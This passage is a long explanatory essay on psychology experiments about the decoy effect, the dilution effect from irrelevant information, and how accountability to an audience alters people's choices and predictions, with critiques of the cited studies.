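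| Instructions before choosing | Job | Candidate | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 66% | 68% |
| Expect to explain your decision | 70% | 83% | 76% |
| Think about the regret you might feel | 45% | 38% | 41% |

The difference between 68% and 76% was not statistically significant, and all of it came from the candidate task. But this is not quite a failure to replicate Simonson. On the same measure, his students chose the favoured option 59% of the time when their choices were confidential and 70% when they were accountable, a difference of about 10 points compared with 8 here. With about 80 people in each group, Connolly and colleagues could not reliably tell an effect of that size from no effect.

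Their instructions may also have been too weak or too mixed. Only 49% of the accountable students recalled expecting to explain themselves. Of those 39 students, 37 chose the favoured option, but they may have differed from the rest in other ways. The instructions also combined being evaluated by others with having to give reasons, and Connolly and colleagues cite earlier work in which these two changed the decoy effect in opposite directions.

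In their written explanations, 38% of accountable students said that the decoy was worse than another option, compared with 15% of those who had received no special instructions. Across the whole experiment, all but one of the 53 people who made this point chose the favoured option, compared with 52% of the others. People wrote the explanations after choosing, so some may have noticed the argument only when they had to explain their choice. Accountable students also wrote much more, which gave them more chances to mention the decoy.

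Thinking about regret removed the attraction effect. In an earlier experiment with 62 students, 87% chose the favoured option normally, compared with 62% when they had been thinking about regret. Connolly and colleagues explain this by who the reason has to satisfy. A stranger who reads the explanation may accept "I picked a winner", but people who imagine being stuck in the wrong job want a better reason.

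This complicates the idea that people have standards for justifying choices to themselves and that an outside audience only makes them care more about meeting those standards. An outside audience may accept different arguments than people accept from themselves, so raising w for an outside audience and raising it for oneself could push a choice in opposite directions.

An audience can also affect choices when there is no decoy. *Making Choices for Others Enhances Preferences for Impoverished Options* found that people choosing for others had a stronger preference for "impoverished" options, plain ones with few notable features, than people choosing for themselves. The paper attributes this to a greater feeling of having to justify the decision. Like a middle option, a plain option gives critics less to object to.

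### Numbers, pictures and flavoured drinks

All of this assumes that the attraction effect is real and reasonably common, which other researchers have disputed. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) noticed in *The Limits of Attraction* that nearly all the successful experiments, including Simonson's, described every option with two numbers. They ran 19 studies in which people learned about at least one feature without numbers, such as by seeing or tasting it, and found no attraction effect in any of them.

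In one study, people tasted cherry, grape and half-strength grape Kool-Aid. The half-strength drink is a natural decoy for normal grape, but adding it reduced the share of people choosing normal grape from 53% to 39%. The drop was not quite statistically significant, and decoys in the 19 studies hurt the option they resembled about as often as they helped it.

Drinks differ from beers and cars in many ways, so Frederick and colleagues kept the options the same and changed only how they presented them. They showed a gamble's chance of winning as either a percentage or the shaded part of a wheel, and a television's picture quality as either a rating or a photograph. The table gives the share of people who chose the option that beats the decoy, without and with the decoy.

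| Choice | People | Described by numbers | Shown as a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, large prizes | 507 | 14% to 28% | 24% to 26% |
| Gambles, small prizes | 791 | 21% to 37% | 34% to 35% |
| Televisions | 240 | 33% to 57% | 53% to 35% |

A repeat of the television study with 4,033 internet users again found an attraction effect with numbers but not with pictures. In a further study, people scored each picture before choosing, and a small effect returned. The share choosing the favoured television rose from 34% to 41%. A similar exercise with gambles produced no effect.

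Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, made 91 attempts to produce the attraction effect and succeeded reliably in 11. Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino (2024), in *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments*, summarise these results as showing the effect more often in attempts that used only numbers (24%) than in those that used words or pictures (4%).

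These failures are hard to explain by reasons alone. Watery grape drink is obviously worse than normal grape drink, which is an argument for choosing the normal one. If a decoy only had to supply a good excuse, the Kool-Aid study should have found an effect. Perhaps the argument is easier to prove with numbers, because people can disagree about how a drink tastes but not about whether $2.80 is less than $3.10. Frederick and colleagues did not test this guess by making people accountable.

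Simonson replied in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications* that failures of this kind are unsurprising. A decoy has little influence if people have a strong preference about something else, such as cherry over grape, or if they don't notice that one option beats another. He argued that the decoy effect often appears in well-designed studies and in real life, especially when price is one of the features.

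The first part of this reply is persuasive, because a tie-breaker can only matter when the options are nearly tied. The second part needs independent evidence of what people noticed. Without it, a defender can explain away any failure by saying that people must have missed the comparison. Price was also a feature in the television studies, and the effect still disappeared when people saw photographs.

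Huber, Payne and Puto's study can also be defended regardless of how often decoys work in shops. Its aim was to find violations of regularity, and a single reliable violation is enough to refute regularity as a general rule. Artificial products described by two numbers are adequate for that purpose, but results from them are poor evidence of how much decoys change ordinary decisions.

Evidence from real sales is limited. Kato and colleagues studied a Japanese site where fans pay artists a monthly subscription. They emailed a random group of artists, encouraging them to add a plan that cost more than an existing one and offered nothing extra. Only 4.4% of the artists who received the email added one, compared with 0.9% of the other artists. Among the 3,952 artists analyzed, sales rose significantly only for those in the middle half by previous sales.

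Kato and colleagues put this rise at about 5.7%, but they seem to have misread their own result. Their estimate is 5.75 on the natural logarithm of sales. That would mean adding a decoy made sales about 300 times as high, which is not believable. Because so few artists followed the advice, the method magnifies any difference between the two groups nearly thirtyfold, including differences due to chance. Fans may also choose to pay more just to support an artist, in which case the expensive plan isn't a decoy.

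The effect has held up in some careful laboratory studies. Castillo found it in gambles for real money under strict controls, though it was smaller than earlier studies had reported. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) measured it in money and found that people still preferred the option that beat the decoy until it cost 8% more than its rival. That modest premium fits the idea that decoys mainly settle close decisions.

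### Explanations that need no audience

People also respond to decoys when nobody is watching, so justification to others cannot be the whole explanation. One alternative is that a decoy changes how good the other options look. Frederick and colleagues illustrate this with three cars:

| Car | Miles per gallon | Price | Cost of each extra mile per gallon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | $25,000 | – |
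| B | 35 | $35,000 | $1,000 (from A to B) |
| C | 36 | $42,000 | $7,000 (from B to C) |

Next to car C, the step from A to B looks like a bargain. This effect doesn't depend on having to defend the choice, but the buyer does need numbers to calculate the rates, which may be why the effect fades when the options are shown as pictures. An extreme decoy may also stretch the range of prices or ratings, making the difference between the two original options look smaller.

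Shen and Liu (2016), in *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences*, tested whether people weigh the features or use the decoy as a shortcut. Students who had first chosen from sets with decoys picked the middle option in a later choice 31% of the time, compared with 47% for students who had first chosen from sets without them. If the students had used the decoy as a shortcut, they would have learned little about what they wanted and should have been more likely to pick the middle option. The result suggests that decoys can change how much people value a feature, which in the model would be a change in V and not only in J.

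Decoys may also work by reducing discomfort. Hedgcock and Rao (2009) scanned people's brains as they chose with and without decoys, and argued that people dislike giving up one good thing to get another and that a decoy lets them avoid some of that discomfort. This is close to reason-based choice, but the aim is to feel better about the decision rather than to justify it.

The most radical alternative is that the effect has little to do with human reasons. Rath and colleagues cite reports of attraction effects in hummingbirds, frogs, honeybees and slime moulds, none of which have to justify their choices. Trueblood and colleagues (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, found context effects in simple perceptual decisions, although Frederick and colleagues could not reproduce their attraction effect. Many mathematical models of choice produce such effects simply by comparing options one feature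 at a time until one option has built up enough of an advantage.

A decoy does not always make people favour the option that beats it. In *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*, Liu and Trueblood offered people small counting jobs that varied in length and difficulty. In one part, participants only chose between jobs, and in another they also had to do the jobs they chose. After they had experience of the work, decoys and middle positions still influenced their choices, but in the opposite direction from usual. The theory that people choose what is easiest to justify would not by itself predict this. Castillo concluded that no existing explanation fully accounts for the attraction effect, and that still seems right.

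None of these explanations directly accounts for the added effect of an audience. In Simonson's experiment, both groups saw the same beers at the same prices, so any change in how the prices looked should have affected both groups equally. Connolly and colleagues make the same point about their own groups.

Extra effort alone seems unlikely to explain why an audience strengthened the attraction effect, unless people direct that effort towards finding something to tell the audience. Accountable people could be more affected by the decoy because they pay more attention and notice it more often, and Simonson's accountable students did take longer over the questionnaire (25.7 minutes against 23.0). But the students who thought about regret reported trying harder than those given no special instructions, and the decoy had no detectable effect on them.

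## Irrelevant information and the dilution effect

Predictions are easier to fault than the beer choices of Simonson's students, which nobody can prove wrong because people want different things from a beer. Suppose two groups predict a student's grades from the same useful evidence, but one group also receives facts that have nothing to do with grades. The extra facts should not make the groups' predictions differ.

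In practice, irrelevant facts do change people's predictions. In *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) describe a 1981 finding by the psychologists Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley. People draw strong conclusions about a student's grades when they learn that he studies either 3 or 31 hours a week. People who also learn, for example, how many plants he keeps predict grades closer to the average, and sometimes much closer. This is the dilution effect, in which adding irrelevant facts to relevant ones makes predictions less extreme. Psychologists call facts that help predict the outcome diagnostic and facts that don't nondiagnostic.

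Tetlock and Boettger expected accountability to make the dilution effect worse. People who know they will have to defend a judgment often consider more of the evidence. This helps in some tasks, for instance by curbing overconfidence, but it could do harm when most of the evidence is useless.

### What an irrelevant fact should do to a prediction

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows why the plants should make no difference. For the belief that a student's grades are above average, it comes to this:

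odds after learning a fact = odds before × (share of above-average students with that feature ÷ share of other students with it)

Suppose half of all students are above average, so the odds start at 1 to 1. The shares in the table are invented.

| What we learn | Above-average students | Other students | Ratio | Chance that grades are above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | – | 50% |
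| Studies 31 hours a week | 10% | 2% | 5 | 83% |
| Also keeps plants | 30% | 30% | 1 | 83% |

Studying 31 hours is five times as common among the better students, so it raises the odds to 5 to 1, or 83%. Keeping plants is equally common in both groups, so it doesn't change the odds, and neither would any number of similar facts. This is strictly true only if keeping plants is also equally common in both groups among students who study 31 hours, because a fact that is uninformative alone can be informative when combined with another.

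People who average the evidence will let irrelevant facts weaken their prediction. If long study hours score 10 as a sign of good grades, adding four irrelevant facts that score 0 each lowers the average from 10 to 2 but leaves the total at 10.

Nisbett and his colleagues explained the effect by similarity. They proposed that people judge how likely a student is to get poor grades by how closely he resembles their picture of a student who does. Features that the student and the picture share increase the resemblance, and features that only one of them has reduce it. A student who studies 3 hours a week fits the picture well. If he also plays tennis and keeps plants, he fits it less well because those details aren't part of the picture, even though neither makes good grades more likely.

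If this is right, an irrelevant fact that is typical of the category should not weaken the prediction. Peters and Rothbart (2000), in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, found support for this in two experiments. Irrelevant facts could weaken a prediction, strengthen it or leave it unchanged, depending on how typical they were of the category. "Dilution" is therefore a slightly misleading name, since it suggests that irrelevant facts always weaken a prediction.

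### Robert, David and an interview afterwards

Tetlock and Boettger asked 160 undergraduates to predict the grade average of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, and the likelihood that David, a patient in psychotherapy, was a child abuser. Some participants learned that David had violent sexual fantasies and a serious drinking problem, and others learned that he wanted to adopt a second child and did volunteer work at a school.

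A quarter of the students received only these relevant facts. Another quarter also received irrelevant ones. They read, for example, that Robert's friends thought him honest, that he played tennis or racquetball three or four times a month, and that he had never dated anyone for longer than two months. The irrelevant facts about David included that he had an IQ of 110, had hurt his back skiing and liked to tell jokes. A third quarter received extra relevant facts that pointed the same way as the first ones. For the last quarter, the extra relevant facts pointed the opposite way, so a Robert who studied 31 hours a week might also find most of his courses boring.

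Tetlock and Boettger checked the irrelevant facts in three ways. They included a fact only if at least 80% of a separate group of 45 students rated it useless for the prediction. Another 15 people judged the facts as a set, in case they meant something in combination, and 40 more considered whether any of them suggested an average person. The last check matters because, if playing tennis occasionally suggested an average student, it would be right to predict average grades for someone who does. The checks measured what students believed about the facts, not whether the facts actually predict grades, but those beliefs are what matter for the experiment.

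Researchers told half of the students that their answers were confidential and that not even the experimenter could trace them. The other half, who were accountable, learned before seeing any evidence that researchers would interview them afterwards, and signed a form allowing the interview to be taped. All students were free to disregard the information, and the instructions suggested that those who found nothing useful in it should predict a grade average of 3.0, roughly the norm at their university, or mark 6 on the 11-point scale for David.

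The table shows how far the average prediction was from these midpoints. Larger numbers mean bolder predictions.

| Evidence | Grades, confidential | Grades, accountable | Abuse, confidential | Abuse, accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts only | 0.575 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Plus irrelevant facts | 0.315 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Plus relevant facts pointing the other way | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
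| Plus relevant facts pointing the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

Irrelevant facts moved everyone's predictions closer to the midpoint, but the effect was stronger for accountable students. An accountable student who was told only that Robert studied 31 hours a week would typically predict a grade average of about 3.6. One who was also told about the tennis and the dating would predict about 3.1. Irrelevant facts removed 82% of the distance from the midpoint in both tasks when students were accountable, compared with 45% in the grade task and 38% in the abuse task when answers were confidential.

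Accountability made a statistically significant difference in both tasks, but not by a wide margin. Each number in the table is an average over only 20 students, and the same students made both predictions, so the second task does not independently confirm the first.

### More than playing safe

Accountable students might simply have avoided bold answers because a prediction near the middle of the scale is hard to criticize. Simonson's students similarly expected a middle option to attract less criticism.

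But with relevant facts alone, accountable students were slightly bolder than the others, at 0.62 against 0.575 for grades and 2.55 against 2.35 for abuse. When they received further relevant facts pointing the same way, they were bolder still, and the gap in the abuse task was a full point on the scale. If they had only been playing safe, they would have been more moderate whatever the evidence, but they moved towards the middle only when the evidence included something they could treat as a reason for moderation.

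This clever design rules out general timidity as an explanation, but not a more selective wish to be able to defend oneself. A student who expects questions about how she used the information may find it awkward to admit that she ignored most of it. When all the facts are relevant, she has no reason to ignore any, so she has nothing awkward to admit. The wish to be able to defend oneself would therefore produce the same pattern.

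### Cheerfulness as a sign of superficiality

Before predicting, every student had five minutes to write down thoughts about Robert or David. Tetlock and Boettger describe accountable students as determined to find something useful in the irrelevant facts, "often to the point of implausibility". One student read Robert's failure to date anyone for more than two months as a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another decided that a cheerful person was probably superficial, which would also hurt grades. A third took occasional tennis as evidence of high energy, which would help.

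They scored this kind of thinking for integrative complexity on a scale from 1 to 7, based on how many different interpretations a writer considers and how far the writer connects them. A note that Robert does nothing but study has one theme and would score 1. A note that he seems ambitious but lacks an overall purpose has two sides and would score higher. The top scores go to notes that explain how several traits work together.

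Among students who received irrelevant facts, the accountable ones averaged 2.10 in both tasks, compared with 1.50 and 1.60 for those whose answers were confidential. Accountability made no difference among students who were given only Robert's study hours. When the extra facts were irrelevant, students with more complex notes also made more moderate predictions (the correlation between complexity and extremity was −0.46 in each task). When the extra facts were relevant and pointed the same way, that correlation was weakly positive, so complex thinkers did not habitually make moderate predictions.

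Accountable people may think in more complex ways and so work the irrelevant facts into their picture of the person. If this were the whole explanation, controlling for complexity should have eliminated the extra dilution, but it only reduced it. The extra dilution was still significant for Robert's grades and fell just short of significance for David (p = 0.08). Tetlock and Boettger called this moderate support at most, which seems fair. "Complex" is also a relative term here, since a note that merely hints at a second interpretation can score 2.10 out of 7.

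This account differs from the justifiability bias seen with the decoys, where Simonson's students seem to have picked an option partly because they could defend it. Tetlock and Boettger's students, while preparing for questions, may have talked themselves into believing what they wrote about Robert. If so, expecting an audience changed their honest opinion, and they would have made the same prediction even if someone had cancelled the interview at the last minute.

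### Why would anyone mention the tennis?

Tetlock and Boettger also raised the most serious objection to their own interpretation. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that people in conversation expect one another to say only what is relevant. When a researcher mentions that Robert plays tennis, a sensible listener may conclude that tennis matters. On this view, the students were cooperating with the researcher by treating the facts they were given as relevant, and it was a mistake to interpret the experiment as though no one had chosen those facts.

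The objection is incomplete, because believing that a fact is relevant doesn't tell a listener whether to raise or lower the prediction. Someone who thinks that tennis must matter, but considers it as likely to be a good sign as a bad one, should by Bayes' rule leave the prediction unchanged. To justify a more moderate prediction, the listener also has to infer something else, perhaps that the researcher mentioned the tennis because it qualifies the other evidence. The students could have inferred this, but nothing in the instructions invited it, and they had explicit permission to ignore whatever they found useless.

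However, accountability may have directly strengthened the conversational pressure. The researchers said the interview would explore which types of information people use to form impressions of others. An accountable student could easily have taken this to mean that the interviewer would ask about each fact. An interview about whether the prediction was right might have had a different effect.

Igou and Bless tested the conversational explanation in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (2005). Their participants judged a product from positive or negative information, some of it mixed with irrelevant facts. The usual dilution appeared, except when the researchers undermined the normal assumption that what one hears is relevant. According to *The dilution effect* (Madsen, Hahn and Vorms, 2017), they did this by telling half of the participants beforehand that some of the information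 might not be relevant to their task.

That is suggestive, but a warning can remove an effect without showing what caused it. The warning might work by cancelling a conversational assumption, or just by reminding people to be selective.

Other experiments suggest that the conversational explanation is incomplete. If people use irrelevant facts because they take them to be relevant, they should stop once they recognise that the facts are irrelevant. But Meyvis and Janiszewski (2002), in *Consumers' Beliefs about Product Benefits*, found that irrelevant product information weakened people's belief that a product would deliver a benefit even after they had acknowledged that the information was irrelevant. Meyvis and Janiszewski propose that shoppers look for evidence that the product will do what they want and sort everything they read into confirming and not confirming, so they group irrelevant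 facts with unfavourable ones. Consistent with this, the effect depended on people having the benefit in mind while they read.

In three experiments with 259 people, Kemmelmeier (2004, *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*) similarly found that telling participants to distinguish relevant from irrelevant facts did not reduce dilution. Dilution disappeared only when participants removed the irrelevant facts before making their judgment.

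Kemmelmeier then challenged Igou and Bless's explanation in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?* (2007). He reanalysed their data and found weak support for it at best. His new experiment with 224 people found no support, and his meta-analysis of the available studies likewise found little or none. In his experiment, only people with a high "personal need for structure", roughly a liking for order and clear-cut situations, showed dilution. Igou defended the original work in *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect* (2007) and pointed out limits in Kemmelmeier's alternative. Kemmelmeier replied in *Is Diagnostic Evidence on the Dilution Effect Weakened* (2007), dismissing most of this but agreeing that the role of people's motivation to process information was an open question.

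Kemmelmeier is more convincing about dilution in general, because an assumption of relevance cannot easily explain why people keep using facts they have just called irrelevant. The cause of the extra dilution under accountability is less settled, because people who expect an interview have a particular reason to care what the interviewer finds relevant.

### Long strides and bright clothes

Madsen and colleagues tried to present evidence so that it did not seem to come from the experimenter. Their participants read a summary of a real court case in which a man called Siem was accused of a fatal assault in Paris. They rated the likelihood of his guilt from 0 to 100, read further evidence and rated it again. The relevant evidence was that Siem had repeatedly threatened the victim in a dispute over drugs. The irrelevant evidence was that he walked with long strides and wore brightly coloured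 clothes. The evidence was presented to some participants as information added to the inquiry and to others as witness testimony.

| Evidence among 185 participants | Guilt before | Guilt after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats, no witness | 60.7 | 69.9 | +9.3 |
| Threats and irrelevant facts, no witness | 64.4 | 69.2 | +4.8 |
| Threats, with a witness | 59.0 | 66.3 | +7.4 |
| Threats and irrelevant facts, with witnesses | 62.7 | 61.3 | −1.4 |

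Irrelevant facts weakened the evidence as measured by the size of the change (p = 0.019), and Madsen and colleagues concluded that dilution does not depend on the experimenter presenting the facts. The support for this conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Without witnesses, the two groups ended within a point of each other, and their changes differed mainly because they started at different levels. With witnesses, the irrelevant facts always came from a drug user with a serious personality disorder, which might reasonably lower anyone's opinion of the case. Readers of a trial summary may also assume that a lawyer calls witnesses for a reason.

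In a second study, 100 people predicted how a jury would react, and the witness giving each piece of evidence varied. When a trustworthy social worker reported the threats and the unreliable witness described the clothes, the estimate of guilt fell from 71.6 on the threats alone to 63.8 with both. When the witnesses swapped roles, there was no dilution. But there was hardly any incriminating effect to dilute, since the unreliable witness's account of the threats had lowered the estimate from 64.2 to 56.1.

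Several participants commented that they expected the prosecution to lose credibility by calling a witness with nothing useful to tell the court. An audience can therefore penalise people for bringing up irrelevant facts, even though it might also question someone who was given such facts and ignored them.

### Auditors, who answer for their judgments all the time

Auditors have to separate relevant from irrelevant information, and they are accountable to superiors and clients for their judgments. *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors' Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode* (Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier, 2017) reviews the experiments on how irrelevant information affects those judgments. Hackenbrack (1992) showed that auditors judge fraud risk less extremely when irrelevant evidence accompanies relevant evidence. Perry (2015), in *A Reexamination of the Dilution of Auditor Misstatement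 Risk Assessments*, found the same effect among 149 auditors and other accounting professionals. Irrelevant client information lowered their high estimates of risk and raised their low ones.

The findings on accountability, however, differ between auditors and students. Hoffman and Patton (1997) reported that auditors diluted their judgments whether or not they were accountable, and Glover (1997) found that accountability had no influence. But in *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence*, Favere-Marchesi and Pincus (2006) found that accountability did affect how often dilution occurred, and how large it was, in a sample of internal auditors. The level of the person to whom the auditors reported made no significant difference.

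Auditors may expect review in any task that looks like an audit. If so, the groups without special instructions already felt accountable, and telling the others to expect questions made little difference. If that explanation is wrong, these results are a reason to doubt that Tetlock and Boettger's finding holds for experienced professionals.

Glover's other result fits their account better. Auditors who were short of time showed less dilution, which Perry attributes to their concentrating on the relevant information. If accountable students erred by trying to use every fact, people without time to do that should be less prone to the error. But time pressure is not a general remedy, because other auditing studies have found that it lowers the quality of the work.

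Eilifsen and colleagues tried a gentler remedy, asking auditors to give their judgments as frequencies instead of probabilities. This reduced dilution, mostly when the irrelevant facts were favorable to the client. They point out that this case matters in practice because someone hiding a fraud has good reason to supply favorable information.

### Which of the two predictions is wrong?

The dilution effect is the difference between the prediction people make from relevant facts alone and the one they make when irrelevant facts are added. Most researchers have assumed that the prediction made with the irrelevant facts is the mistaken one. But Robert, the student whose grades people predicted, is fictional, so there are no real grades to compare either prediction with.

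Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues (2020), in *A dilution effect without dilution*, used a task with objectively correct answers and found the usual dilution effect in five experiments. To their surprise, people were fairly accurate when they judged relevant and irrelevant evidence together, but overestimated the strength of the relevant evidence when they had it alone. The best-fitting explanation was that people fill in the missing evidence with a biased guess. For example, someone who knows only that Robert studies 31 hours a week may assume that his other traits also fit a studious person.

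This may not hold in every task. *Improving judgment accuracy by sequential adjustment*, which deals with estimates of diamond prices and cars' fuel economy, describes a tendency to underuse highly valid cues when they appear next to weak ones, which is dilution in the traditional sense.

Recent research still finds the dilution effect. *The Moral Dilution Effect* (2025) reports four studies with 2,535 people, who judged good and bad characters less extremely when the descriptions included irrelevant details. The effect was more robust for the bad characters. The details did not appear to work by making wrongdoers seem more human, which would have been an obvious explanation.

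Given Sanborn and colleagues' result, accountable students may have ended up closer to the truth about a real Robert, since 31 hours of study a week might predict grades less well than people think. But they would have done so by accident. Their predictions were as extreme as everyone else's when they had only the relevant facts, and became more moderate only when they also heard about the tennis, so they had no special insight into how weakly study hours predict grades.

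### Using more of the evidence without sorting it better

Accountability could have improved these predictions by leading students to use the relevant facts more or the irrelevant ones less. It did the first. Accountable students made bolder predictions when additional relevant facts pointed the same way, as they should, and contradictory facts also had the effect they should.

Students who weigh evidence well should respond much more to a fact that contradicts the first one than to an irrelevant fact. Accountability made this difference smaller. When answers were confidential, contradictory facts brought predictions 0.14 closer to the average grade than irrelevant facts did, and 1.3 points closer on the abuse scale. Among accountable students, these differences shrank to 0.035 and 0.2. Contradictory facts had already moved predictions nearly to the midpoint, so they could not have moved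 them much further. The differences shrank because irrelevant facts gained influence when they should have lost it. Accountable students were also somewhat less confident in their predictions overall.

In a 2011 online exchange about Igou's *Judgments and decisions based on attempts to disambiguate the given information*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier suggested that people take irrelevant facts into account because they find it hard to justify ignoring them. Telling them that the facts were chosen at random gives them a justification, which would explain why such disclaimers can make dilution disappear. Nobody in the exchange tested the idea, but it explains the effect of an interview at least as well as complex thinking does.

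It also suggests why accountable people might resist the remedy that worked for Kemmelmeier's participants, who had to discard the irrelevant facts before judging. A student who discards the fact that Robert plays tennis must be ready to argue to the interviewer that it means nothing, which may be harder than giving the weak answer that it shows energy.

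## When having to justify a judgment improves it

Accountable students misjudged Robert partly because they tried to use every fact they had about him. The same habit should help in tasks where people normally use too little of the evidence, and Tetlock and Boettger cite three earlier experiments in which it did. In one, people who expected to justify their view of a legal case remembered the evidence better and did not give extra weight to what they read first. In another, accountable people judging an essay's author made more allowance for the pressures on that author.

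The remaining experiment is especially useful because its questions had right answers. In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, Tetlock and Kim (1987) showed participants how real people had answered 16 items on a personality test and asked them to predict those people's other answers. Accountable participants made more accurate predictions and were more realistic about how far to trust them. More complex thinking seemed to explain both improvements, whereas with Robert it went along with more dilution.

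### Copying, self-criticism and self-defence

To explain such mixed results, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested a model that Tetlock had proposed a few years earlier. The model assumes that people avoid mental effort when they can, so how they deal with an audience depends on whether they know its views and whether they have already taken a position.

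People who know their audience's views and have not committed to a position can agree with the audience, which Tetlock calls the acceptability heuristic. For example, a junior analyst whose boss expects a ceasefire to collapse can predict that it will collapse without weighing the evidence.

An analyst who has no idea what the boss thinks can't take this shortcut. The analyst has to imagine objections from several directions and prepare an answer to each. Tetlock calls this pre-emptive self-criticism. It is the response most likely to improve a judgment, because someone who looks for objections while still free to change their mind may find one that is correct.

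People who have already taken a position want to look willing to stand by it, so they put most of their effort into finding reasons why they are right and their critics are wrong. Tetlock calls this defensive bolstering. In a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board of directors.

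People can also combine these responses, for example by guessing what a stranger probably thinks and moving towards it while also preparing for objections.

### Expecting a liberal, a conservative or a stranger

Tetlock and his colleagues randomly assigned 325 people to eight groups and asked for their opinions on racial quotas in admissions and hiring, tuition fees at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and the death penalty. Some participants expected their answers to stay confidential. The rest expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some of them knew that this person was consistently liberal, some knew that the person was consistently conservative, and some knew nothing about the person's views.

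Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts on the issues before rating the policies, and half rated the policies first. The researchers scored the thoughts for complexity on the same 1-to-7 scale that Tetlock and Boettger used for the notes about Robert. For example, a participant who wrote only that the death penalty is barbaric scored 1, while one who thought that some crimes call for it but worried about executing an innocent person scored 3.

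The table gives the average complexity of the thoughts and the average opinion. Opinion scores also run from 1 to 7, with higher scores for more liberal views.

| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, ratings first | Opinion, thoughts first | Opinion, ratings first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
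| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

People responded in all three ways. Expecting to justify their views to a stranger made people's thoughts more complex if they had not yet rated the policies and simpler if they had. People who wrote down their thoughts before rating the policies also shifted their ratings towards the views of a partner whose politics they knew, by about 0.7 points for a liberal and 0.4 for a conservative.

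Two results fit the model less well. First, people who rated the policies at once gave opinions that hardly differed whoever they expected to meet, though they should have agreed with their audience too if doing so is an effortless shortcut. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that the people whose opinions did shift had made an effort to see the issues as their partner would. Second, taking a position did not simplify thinking in the confidential groups. People became more one-sided only when they had taken a position and expected to defend it.

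The experiment's main weakness as evidence about accuracy is that it measured complexity. The death penalty has no agreed right answer, and a simple view can be correct. Even the most complex group averaged only about 2 out of 7, so its members were mostly just beginning to consider a second side. Still, the thoughts participants wrote down were probably more than a show for the audience, because the researchers had told even the accountable groups that these thoughts would stay confidential and that the conversation would be about their ratings.

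### What kind of audience helps

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on when accountability weakens biases, strengthens them or makes no difference. In their account, people are most likely to think self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will be accountable to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also want accuracy, care about how people reach their judgments, be reasonably well informed, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

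Few real audiences meet all of these conditions. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017), a magazine for American federal managers, that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

Most of the conditions work by removing an easy way to satisfy the audience. Early warning matters because people who learn of a review after studying the evidence have probably already formed an opinion and will spend the remaining time defending it. The 1989 experiment supports this only indirectly, since all of its accountable participants knew about the conversation from the start. It tested the effect of having taken a position, and an early warning reaches people before they take one.

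People can't copy their audience's views if they don't know them. But if the audience wants something other than accuracy, they will usually provide that instead. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of forecasters whose audience rewards humorous explanations. The audience also has to know enough to notice a bad argument. A mechanic can tell a customer who knows nothing about engines almost any plausible story about a repair, but has to be more careful with another mechanic.

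Legitimacy matters because people who think the questions are insulting or none of the audience's business may resent them and do the minimum. In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) cite much research in which people react badly to controls that treat them as lazy or incompetent. They also point out that a few words can change the tone, as when "we ask that you explain" becomes "you will be required to explain". But they say the effects of such signals on decisions still need proper study, so there is less evidence for this condition than for not knowing the audience's views.

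Meeting the conditions does not guarantee a better judgment. Tetlock and Boettger's students knew about the interview in advance and did not know the interviewer's views, yet accountability increased dilution. Accountability also increased the effect of decoys on Simonson's students, who did not know their classmates' tastes.

Tetlock thought that people facing an unknown audience would look for objections, while Simonson thought they would look for an argument that nobody could dispute. Both can be right, depending on whether the task offers such an argument. The buyer of the $2.80 beer can point to the decoy and stop thinking. Someone with mixed feelings about the death penalty has no such argument and must work through the objections.

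The experiments may also make accountability look more helpful than it usually is. City Ethics' *Summer Reading*, a commentary on Jonathan Haidt's book *The Righteous Mind*, points out that Tetlock's studies did not involve self-interest or strong emotions. An official defending a decision that benefits a friend has more to protect than a student discussing nuclear weapons with a stranger.

### Grading one's own essay

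Accountability reduced people's tendency to rate themselves too highly in *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement* (Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues, 2002). In the study, 77 students wrote a page on whether the United States should explore Mars and then graded their own essays on five qualities, including clarity, style and logic. Before grading, 41 of them learned that they would have ten minutes to explain and defend their grades to a doctoral student who had a master's degree in logic and English composition and had won awards for writing and teaching. The other 36 expected their grades to remain anonymous.

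The accountable students gave themselves an average grade of 6.31 on a scale from 1 (an F) to 9 (an A), while the anonymous students averaged 6.82. The difference is about half the step from a B minus to a B, and it was only just statistically significant.

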